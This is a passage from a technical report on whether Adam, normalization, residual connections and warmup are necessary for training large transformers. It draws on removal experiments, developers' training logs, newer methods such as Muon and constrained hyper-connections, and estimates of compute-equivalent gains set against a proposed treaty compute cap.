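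| Model size (parameters) | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | SGD's loss with both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.87 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 |

In the largest model, the caps cut SGD's disadvantage from 57 to about 3.5 per cent, but a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Going from the 350-million-parameter model to the 1-billion-parameter one took about seven times as much compute and lowered Adam's loss by 0.27. The remaining gap of 0.09 is a third of that, so closing it might take very roughly twice the compute. The original 57 per cent gap was also partly due to tuning. Glentis and colleagues fixed SGD's momentum at 0.9, while Zhao and colleagues had found that SGD needs more and used 0.98. In Chenxiang Zhang's 50-million-parameter model, SGD with tuned momentum and a cap on the whole gradient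 finished only 8 per cent behind Adam.

### Training without normalization

In a transformer, removing normalization and putting nothing in its place usually ruins training, as Zhang and Sennrich saw with their translation model. Recent work has therefore looked for simpler replacements. Jiachen Zhu and colleagues proposed one of them, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), in their 2025 paper *Transformers without Normalization*:

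output = γ × tanh(α × value) + β

The function tanh is S-shaped, and its output stays between −1 and 1. The network learns α, β and γ. DyT keeps values within limits but does not adjust to their size, because it treats each value separately and never computes a mean or a spread. For the inputs 2, 4, 4 and 10 used earlier, with α at 0.2, tanh gives 0.38, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.96. If the inputs were ten times as large, all four results would be above 0.999 and nearly identical, whereas layer normalization would give the same output as before.

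Its successor, Derf, uses a similar curve and adds a learned shift. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, chose it after a search through many candidate functions:

| Task | Layer normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (accuracy) | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Generating images (a distance from real images, lower is better) | 45.91 | 45.66 | 43.94 |
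| Classifying DNA sequences (accuracy) | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

Derf's advantage may not carry over to large language models. It fitted the training data less well than normalization did, and Chen and colleagues attribute its better scores to generalization, meaning that it lost less accuracy on new data. A language model that reads most of its text only once has little chance to overfit, so a method that mainly reduces overfitting would help it less. DyT has been tested directly at a larger size. Zhu and colleagues trained language models of up to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and DyT performed about as well as RMSNorm.

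The most informative experiment tested which properties a replacement for normalization needs. When Chen and colleagues replaced each normalization step in an image transformer with multiplication by a learned number, training failed. When they also clipped all values at a fixed limit, the network reached 82.0 to 82.2 per cent accuracy, almost as good as with layer normalization. The choice of limit, from 0.5 to 5, made little difference. Functions without any limit could also work if they grew slowly enough. The network seems to need some way to stop large values from growing, but the particular method seems to matter little.

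A model can lower its loss by making its output scores larger, which makes its predictions more confident. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) finds that the last normalization step, just before the prediction, also removes this incentive. When the experiment phased out that step too, a penalty that tied the scores to a fixed scale kept them from growing.

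### Training without residual connections

Plain image networks can train without residual connections, though less accurately, but a deep transformer without them also has to avoid rank collapse. In their 2023 paper *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He and colleagues prevented this by choosing starting weights and changing the attention layers so that each position at first attends mostly to itself. Their deep transformers, which had neither residual connections nor normalization, matched standard ones on two text datasets after about five times as many training steps. Transformers with residual connections but no normalization trained at normal speed, which suggests that removing the residual connections caused most of the slowdown.

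If the factor of five held for large models, a result that takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP with residual connections would take 10²⁴ FLOP without them, which is the most that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow.

Bobby He and Thomas Hofmann later removed the residual connection around the attention sub-layer without slowing training per step. However, their attention layers started out by copying each token unchanged, which in effect moved much of the shortcut inside the layer. For image networks, James Martens and colleagues had already come close to normal training speed without residual connections in 2021, but they needed K-FAC, an optimizer that uses extra computation to estimate curvature.

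### Training without warmup

Warmup is the easiest of the four to replace. Several substitutes, such as the pre-norm layout and RAdam, had already worked in small experiments. In 2024, Atli Kosson and colleagues trained small GPT-style models and found that warmup helps partly because it keeps the first updates from turning the weights too far from their original direction. When they changed the optimizer to limit the size of its updates directly, the models needed much less warmup or none.

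In models trained with warmup, its exact length seems to matter little. Srećković and colleagues varied it from 5 to 20 per cent of training and found that the length did not explain the gap between Adam and SGD. Zhao and colleagues got small improvements at best from a longer warmup, except with SGD, which was more sensitive. These tests provide little evidence about removing warmup altogether. Most of the optimizer comparisons described above don't test that either, because they gave both Adam and SGD a warmup phase.

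### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call a technique necessary for large models can mean quite different things. They may mean that nothing trains without that particular technique. They may mean that nothing trains without it or some substitute that does the same job. Or they may only mean that it is the cheapest method anyone knows. The experiments support different answers:

| Technique | Does anything train without it? | Does anything train without it or a substitute? | Is it the cheapest known option? |
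|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes, with Signum, Lion or Adafactor | Yes, but SGD is much worse with large batches | Roughly tied with Adafactor and Lion; far cheaper than SGD |
| Normalization | Yes, with DyT, Derf or a simple limit on values | Apparently not in deep transformers | Roughly tied with DyT |
| Residual connections | Yes, with specially prepared attention layers | Apparently not in deep transformers | Yes, by a factor of about five in one study |
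| Warmup | Yes, with pre-norm or a modified optimizer | Unclear, since the successful recipes calm the first steps in other ways | Yes, because it costs almost nothing |

None of the four techniques is strictly necessary. Residual connections have the strongest claim, because the known substitutes either need much more computation or copy the input in some other way. Normalization is nearly as hard to do without, but a very simple substitute worked once people knew what to look for. Adam's important ingredient is a way of evening out step sizes, above all in the output layer, and RMSProp already had one. Even with Muon, a newer optimizer, people usually train the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization gains with Adam. No known alternative to warmup needs less computation, partly because warmup is so simple that a substitute could save almost nothing.

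Whether these techniques are the most efficient options depends partly on what people have tried so far. Engineers have spent years adjusting model designs to work well with Adam and residual connections, and far less time on the alternatives. An experiment that removes one technique from a recipe built around it therefore probably overstates how much worse off the field would have been if that technique had never existed.

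### From small models to the largest

Most of these experiments are tiny by current standards. The largest run by Zhao and colleagues took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or about 1/5,000 of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the proposed treaty. The 70-billion-parameter test of DyT, at about 8 × 10²² FLOP, is a rare exception. Nobody has published a comparable test of a frontier model without residual connections, because a laboratory would have to spend several times its usual budget on a model it expected to be worse.

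Some gaps clearly change with size. The gap between SGD and Adam widens as batches grow, and larger clusters need larger batches. A cleaner residual path helped Kaiming He's deepest network most. Other gaps show no clear trend. With both caps, SGD's loss was 4.2 per cent above Adam's at 130 million parameters, 3.2 per cent at 350 million and 3.6 per cent at 1 billion. Three measurements across an eightfold range of sizes are too few to predict the gap in a model a hundred times larger.

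Small experiments also give the alternatives an advantage that a large run would not. Orvieto and Gower could use hundreds of runs to find the best settings for each optimizer, while a laboratory training its largest model may get one attempt. An optimizer that works acceptably with imperfect settings is therefore more useful than its best score suggests, and SGD did badly with imperfect settings. Reliability also matters more when a run is hard to repeat. When Glentis and colleagues trained their smallest model with plain SGD from four different random starts, three runs ended at a loss of about 5.05 and the fourth at 6.13. They could repeat a run of that size in about two hours on four processors. A similar failure in a months-long run on thousands of chips would waste far more time and computing, and an experiment lasting a few hours gives little idea of how often it would happen.

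## Records of large training runs and the methods now replacing the originals

Developers' accounts of their own training runs are the closest thing to a removal experiment for frontier models. These accounts show how training could fail even with all four techniques in place, and the recent ones also show which of those techniques developers have kept.

### Loss spikes and restarts

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which sometimes fades by itself and sometimes ruins the run. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, had about 20 of them, while the smaller PaLM models had none. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues, who trained PaLM, wrote that the spikes came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in training, even though they were capping the length of the gradient. After each spike, the team went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about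 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. Training then got past that point without trouble, but the team had no explanation for the spikes. Bad text alone was not the cause, because the same batches did no harm when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint.

Meta released a more detailed record. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 processors, and Meta also published the engineers' logbook. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint by looking at the size of the last layer's outputs, which had jumped when training failed, and at the loss scaler, which had collapsed. The loss scaler is a multiplier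 that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic.

While trying to stop these divergences, they briefly switched the run from AdamW to plain SGD. Training soon stalled, and they switched back. This is a rare record of a model this large training without Adam, and it agrees with the small-scale comparisons, but it is weak evidence. AdamW had trained the model up to the switch, the run was already unstable, and Glentis and colleagues later showed that SGD needs quite different settings to do well.

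Susan Zhang and colleagues also copied most of their settings from OpenAI's GPT-3, partly "to reduce risk of training instabilities". Other developers have the same incentive, since a team that can afford only one large run will prefer a recipe that has already worked. The many large models trained with Adam and warmup are therefore not independent tests of those methods. Two years later, the Japanese project behind *LLM-jp* (2024) still said that the mechanism of these instabilities was not fully understood, and expected to deal with them by trial and error.

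### Attention scores that grow too large

One cause of divergence is now fairly well understood. In an attention sub-layer, each position has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The network scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by the square root of the list's length. A function called softmax then turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the scores are ten times as large, the first position gets 99.995 per cent. Small changes in the scores now have almost no effect on the output, so the gradient that should correct them nearly vanishes.

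In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google describe enlarging an image transformer. At around 8 billion parameters, the training loss diverged after a few thousand steps because the attention scores kept growing. They solved this by applying layer normalization to the queries and keys before computing the scores. If each query and key has 128 entries, no score can then exceed about 11, apart from the effect of the learned gains.

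The remedy, query-key normalization, had already been published. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) cites a 2020 conference paper on it by Alex Henry and colleagues. A reviewer reading that paper would have had little reason to connect it with image models that nobody had yet managed to train.

### Making a small model fail like a large one

Studying these failures takes a lot of compute if every experiment needs a huge model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failures in small models by raising the learning rate. They trained language models with a few million to 4.8 billion parameters, mostly at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

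Without query-key normalization, training failed at lower learning rates as the models grew. A large model at an ordinary learning rate can therefore have the same problem as a small model at a high one. With query-key normalization, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

To compare training recipes, the researchers measured how much a badly chosen learning rate raises the final loss. They calculated a recipe's sensitivity by subtracting the best final loss from the final loss at each rate and averaging the differences, counting a failed run as if it had stayed at its starting loss. For example, if three rates give losses of 3.0, 3.2 and a failure, and the starting loss is 10, the sensitivity is (0 + 0.2 + 7) / 3 = 2.4. Query-key normalization greatly lowered sensitivity, but sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster when they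 added layers than when they made the layers wider. A longer warmup also lowered sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models, some of which were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 without it. This is some evidence that warmup becomes more useful as models grow, although few developers would train a large model at such a high rate.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced a second failure, which the PaLM team had reported. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting 1,000 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop all the scores from drifting down together. The PaLM team added a small penalty, called z-loss, that keeps the scores near a fixed level. Wortsman's team saw the same drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and z-loss fixed it.

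They also predicted that a larger model would diverge. In their smaller models, every run whose largest attention score went above 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the growth of that score with model size, and it implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

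A developer can therefore check the stability of a new recipe for a small fraction of the cost of a large run, and so could a reviewer with a modest budget. But the check works best for problems that someone has already seen. Wortsman and colleagues knew which scores to watch because larger models had failed first, and they based their limit of 10,000 on runs that had diverged. They also studied slow divergence, whereas PaLM's problem was sudden spikes.

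"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" looked for problems nobody had reported and found one. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the largest model tested they had become about as small as the ε in Adam's denominator, which makes Adam's steps too small. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. Kingma and Ba had chosen the default of 10⁻⁸ for networks with a few million parameters, and it was a poor choice for networks a thousand times larger.

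### Muon

Adam adjusts each weight separately, although most of a transformer's weights belong to tables that act as a unit. Muon, the optimizer that several developers now use for these tables, adjusts each table as a whole. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out a version that works as follows for a table of weights W with gradient G:

1. M = μ × previous M + G
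2. N = μ × M + G
3. O = N with all its singular values set to about 1
4. Rescale O so that its entries have a standard size.
5. new W = old W − η × λ × old W − η × O

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and μ is 0.95. The first two lines are a form of momentum, and line 3 is new. A table stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretching factors.

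If N has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it triples any input whose two numbers are equal and leaves an input such as (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Muon replaces N with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which scale both directions equally. If the same table were the first gradient in a run, Adam would keep only the signs and use the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). That update doubles inputs in the first direction and reduces inputs in the second to zero. Muon can therefore learn faster in directions where the gradient is consistently weak.

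Computing singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses repeated multiplication. It divides the table by its overall size, which brings every singular value to 1 or below. Each round of multiplication then changes a singular value s into:

a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

DeepSeek runs eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315, then two more with 2, −1.5 and 0.5. In the example, the two values start at 0.95 and 0.32 and are 0.75 and 0.94 after one round. They stay roughly that size until the last two rounds bring them to 1. A much smaller value, such as 0.001, grows about 3.4-fold per round at first and reaches a similar size after six rounds.

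Keller Jordan and six colleagues released Muon in 2024 as a blog post with code, so a reviewer who read only papers would have missed it. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) still cites the post. The early evidence consisted of speed records listed on the code's PyPI download page, *Muon opimizer*. Muon cut the time to reach 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one processor. It also made the fastest known training of a small GPT-2 model 1.35 times faster.

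The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted Muon to large language models by adding weight decay and changing the rescaling in line 4. After line 3, the entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 table have a typical size of 1/64, and larger tables have smaller entries. Moonshot multiplies the entries by the square root of the table's longer side and then by 0.2, which makes the updates about as large as AdamW's. PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard optimizer, and according to its documentation, this rescaling lets developers reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. DeepSeek rescales in almost the same way, with 0.18 instead of 0.2.

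In 2025 Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike".

Moonshot chose Muon because good training text is becoming scarce and, *Kimi K2* argues, models trained with Muon learn more from each token. But Muon also introduced instabilities, so Moonshot added QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when the attention scores grow too large. It called the combination MuonClip. The extra step takes little time. In the small-model tests of *Musec* (2026), MuonClip was consistently the slowest of the Muon-type optimizers, but only by a few per cent.

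Moonshot's success may also have depended on luck. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the software libraries of the time happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, and that later versions stopped doing so. K2's many small experts also kept its tables small, so the multiplications took less computation. A developer with larger tables or a different way of dividing the work among chips could find Muon much less convenient.

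### A fair race against AdamW

Inventors of new optimizers often claim that their methods train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these claims rested on badly tuned comparisons. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

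They then tuned AdamW and ten competitors one setting at a time, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on amounts of text ranging from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, to eight times as many. To measure a competitor's speedup, they worked out how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as much text as the competitor.

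| Model size | Advantage of the best optimizers over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | Up to 1.4 times |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |
| 7 billion (a forecast for Muon) | Slightly worse than AdamW |

In the smaller models, the fastest optimizers all updated each table of weights as a whole, as Muon does. At 1.2 billion parameters, the small speed advantage that remained had no visible effect on what the model could do. Across ten tests of reading and reasoning, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 per cent and the Muon model 66.98.

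Given these results, small-scale speed records seem to be poor guides to savings in large models. A test of Muon at 130 million parameters would have overstated its value, and a small test would have made Kaiming He's cleaner residual block seem less valuable than it is.

The forecast for 7 billion parameters is much less certain than the measurements. It comes from curves fitted to 16 runs, none on a model larger than 1.2 billion parameters, and training K2 took roughly 2,000 times as much computation as the largest of those models. The speedups also grew with the amount of text per parameter, and Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on very large amounts of text relative to the number of parameters each token uses. Another benchmark, by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, ranked Muon below two other optimizers. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team used much smaller batches.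 If they are right, Muon benefits from large batches such as DeepSeek's, which hold up to 94.4 million tokens.

The case for using Muon to train trillion-parameter models rests mainly on the judgement of two companies that chose it. Neither has reported a matching run with AdamW, which would have cost about as much as training the model itself.

### Wider residual paths

Developers have also begun to change the residual connection. Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single path through the network with several parallel streams. If X holds all the streams, each layer computes:

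new X = B × X + C × F(A × X)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The network learns all three. *go-mHC* (2026) shows that an ordinary residual connection is the special case in which there is one stream and A, B and C all equal 1. Extra streams let the network carry more information from layer to layer and add little computation, because F still works on an input of the original size.

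The weakness of hyper-connections is B, the learned table that the old signal passes through at every layer. The effects of these tables multiply, whereas an ordinary residual network carries the old signal through each addition unchanged. DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers often made training numerically unstable, much as Kaiming He and colleagues had found in 2016 when they altered the shortcuts in a 110-layer network.

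DeepSeek's remedy, published in *mHC* (2025), requires that B contain no negative numbers and that each of its rows and columns add up to 1. If two streams have the values 10 and 2, an unconstrained table with the rows (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1) turns them into 11.2 and 3.2. The total rises from 12 to 14.4, and it rises by another fifth at the next layer. A table that satisfies the rule, with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), turns them into 9.2 and 2.8, and the total stays at 12. Multiplying any number of such tables together gives another table that satisfies the rule, so the mixing can't make the signal explode at any depth. To produce a suitable B, the network makes every entry positive, then alternately divides the columns and rows by their sums for 20 rounds.

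The rule can make the streams more alike. In the example, the difference between them falls from 8 to 6.4 in one layer, and would fall to less than 1 after ten if every layer mixed them in the same way. The rule also prevents the network from subtracting one stream from another. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that the rule restores stability but argues that it limits what the network can express, and proposes a looser one.

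Moonshot's Attention Residuals take a different approach, replacing the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted one. They address the shrinking share that each layer contributes to the main path in the pre-norm layout, which Moonshot calls dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer scores the outputs of all earlier layers and softmax turns the scores into weights, so a layer can draw heavily on one earlier output and ignore another. To save memory, the practical version adds up the outputs within groups of layers and weights the groups.

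*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built with this method, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another developer's model that uses it. However, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) found that in a 0.6-billion-parameter model the weights in the deep layers became nearly uniform, which would defeat the method's purpose. That test applied the weights to running totals, which resemble one another more than separate layer outputs do, so its result may not apply to Moonshot's version.

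### What current recipes keep

DeepSeek's 2026 report describes its training recipe in unusual detail. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

| | Original transformer, 2017 | OPT-175B, 2022 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
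| Normalization | Layer normalization | Layer normalization | RMSNorm, also on queries and keys |
| Residual path | Plain addition | Plain addition | Four streams with constrained mixing |
| Warmup | 4,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Learning rate after warmup | Falls straight away | Falls steadily to a tenth of the peak | Stays flat for most of training, then falls to a tenth |

Warmup has changed least. Its share of training fell from 4 per cent in 2017 to well under 1 per cent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only because runs have become longer. DeepSeek still uses Adam for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization gains, as is usual with Muon. It sets Adam's ε to 10⁻²⁰, far below the original default and in line with the warning from Wortsman and colleagues. The newer residual path is more elaborate, but DeepSeek had to constrain it to recover the stability that plain addition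 provides. The replacements for Adam and the residual connection therefore build on the originals, and could not simply have been used in their place in 2015.

Even this recipe did not prevent loss spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges" and says that the spikes returned after going back to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make these values worse. When a spike occurs, the system goes back a short way and temporarily assigns tokens using a slightly older copy of the weights. This slows training by about 20 per cent while it is switched on. DeepSeek also limits certain values inside the experts to between −10 and 10, a crude cap like the one that Chen and colleagues found could replace normalization in an image transformer. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand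 why either remedy works.

Kimi K2 had no spikes and DeepSeek-V4 had many, but we can't infer much about MuonClip from this, because the two models also differ in their attention layers, residual paths, routing and data. Claims about progress between generations have the same problem. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model beats the previous generation on most tests while using 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion, but DeepSeek changed the optimizer, the residual path, the attention layers and the training text between the two. Moonshot credits Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, a figure that also covers all of its changes together. Without a control run that differs in only one respect, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from Muon or from a new residual path.

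Published accounts are also a skewed sample, because companies have little reason to describe large runs they abandoned. A recipe that fails at full size may therefore leave no public record. The most complete log, in *OPEN-1B* (2026), is of a small model trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens. The optimizer skipped ten of those steps, and the developers checked each restart by repeating steps and comparing the results exactly. OPT's logbook covers a far larger model but dates from 2022.

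OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost nothing about how they train their leading models. They may still use all four techniques in roughly their original form, or they may have replaced some.

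## Estimates of how much progress the techniques account for

Companies rarely publish control runs at full size, so researchers have to estimate a technique's contribution from small experiments or the historical record. They usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. In experiments on a very small model, Adam and pre-norm each had a gain of less than two. The change from LSTMs to transformers had a much larger gain, which grew with the amount of compute. Neither of the two main studies measured residual connections or warmup.

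### What the measure means

Suppose an old recipe needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new recipe needs 2 × 10¹⁸. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = old compute / new compute = 6 × 10¹⁸ / 2 × 10¹⁸ = 3

If the gain was still threefold at a larger size, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old training recipe.

The gain may change with size, however. Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The excess loss above that floor tends to follow a power law:

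excess loss = k × compute^(−a)

If two recipes have the same exponent a and differ only in k, the gain is the same at every scale. If the old recipe instead has an exponent of 0.08 and the new one 0.10, halving the excess loss takes about 5,800 times as much compute with the old recipe and 1,024 times as much with the new one. Each halving therefore multiplies the gain by 5.7. Researchers call such a method scale-dependent, and a figure for its gain means little without the amount of compute at which it applies.

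### Taking a modern transformer apart

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published language models in 2024. They concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite comes from this estimate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the estimate could be about ten times too high, because efficiency and compute tended to rise together in the models that Ho and colleagues studied. A survey of finished models also can't isolate the effect of Adam or warmup, because nearly all the recent ones use both.

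Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the total from removal experiments. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
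| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older to newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| Older to newer non-linear function | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | Under 1.05 |

Adam and AdamW performed about equally well. The pre-norm figure is in line with Xiong and colleagues' results on BERT, a much larger model, where the saving in updates amounts to a 1.4-fold gain.

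A loss of 5.3 is very poor, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because it was the lowest loss that every altered model could reach. A transformer reaches it with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a billionth of the treaty's proposed cap.

The separate gains also don't multiply. The researchers reversed the normalization, word-order, non-linear-function and schedule changes together to get something close to the 2017 transformer. The individual gains implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much, less than the figure for pre-norm alone. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work even worse than it did in a Model T. Testing a single part this way would exaggerate how much it had contributed to progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted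 to many model sizes, while individual training curves gave 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

### The gain that grows with compute

To see whether gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. As compute increased, the modern and 2017-style transformers improved at nearly the same rate, and so did transformers trained with Adam and with SGD. The LSTMs improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the trend to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77-fold, compared with the 60-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated.

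Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used figures from the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. The base transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23-fold. A reviewer in June 2017 could have done the same division and seen that the transformer was far more efficient than competing systems.

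Extending the trends to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts models | About 2.6 |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply. By this measure, the refinements since 2017, including moving the normalization, contributed very little.

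The second factor is linked to warmup. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that following these rules meant training on too little text, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan and colleagues erred partly because they used the same number of warmup steps in every run. A fixed warmup takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so it can distort comparisons between them. If so, developers misallocated compute partly because of a warmup setting that nobody had thought important.

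The total of 3,360 is a rough estimate. By the usual formula, the largest transformer in the study took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to more than 10²² FLOP. In the first version of the paper, which used smaller LSTMs, the total for 2023 was 6,930, about twice the current figure. The main conclusion changed much less. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, attributed 91 per cent of the gains up to 2025 to the same two changes when it announced the first version.

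The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else, its models will seem to become more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so measured against that baseline they show no progress. Treaty drafters would therefore need to know which baseline a figure such as "threefold a year" uses before relying on it to estimate how quickly a cap will become less effective.

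### Layer normalization at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues measured layer normalization directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps on web text, then checked how soon a model with layer normalization reached the baseline's final loss:

| | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's lowest loss | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| Lowest loss with layer normalization | 3.725 | 3.498 |
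| Steps needed to match the baseline | About 27,200 | About 35,200 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization as useful at any scale, but the gain was noticeably smaller in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs were short, whereas the full-size model would normally train for about 600,000 steps. It is also surprising that the baseline trained at all without normalization, since Zhang and Sennrich's translation model failed without it. Sanderson and colleagues don't say whether they replaced it with anything.

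They also calculated a gain from the 2016 layer normalization paper, in which one recurrent network needed only 60 per cent of the usual training steps. That gives 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A reviewer could have made the same calculation on the day the paper appeared, and the result would have fallen between the two later measurements. The reviewer would still not have known that developers would use layer normalization, or a close variant, in nearly every large language model.

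Two other methods in the study did much worse in the smaller model than in the larger one. Sparse attention, in which each position attends to only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it nearly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, had gains of 0.67 and 0.93. A reviewer who tested only the smaller model would have concluded that both methods were harmful.

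### What the experiments leave out

These studies cover much less of the four techniques than it appears from their tables. Gundlach and colleagues compared three learning-rate schedules, which all begin with a linear warmup and differ in how the rate falls afterwards. The difference of under 5 per cent therefore does not measure the effect of removing warmup.

The comparison of AdamW with SGD used small batches, and Srećković and colleagues found that SGD does best with those. Each batch held 64 sequences of 128 tokens, or 8,192 tokens in all. DeepSeek's largest batches are more than 11,000 times that size. Gundlach and colleagues write that they found it "nearly impossible" to scale a transformer trained with SGD when the batch size was above 128. Their finding that Adam's advantage stays constant as compute grows therefore applies only to small batches, whereas developers of large models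 increase the batch size as they scale up.

The figure of 1.67 also applies only to transformers. Most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or plain SGD, so a careful measurement of Adam on the leading language models of 2016 might have found no gain. The transformer, which made Adam valuable for language, appeared two and a half years after the Adam paper.

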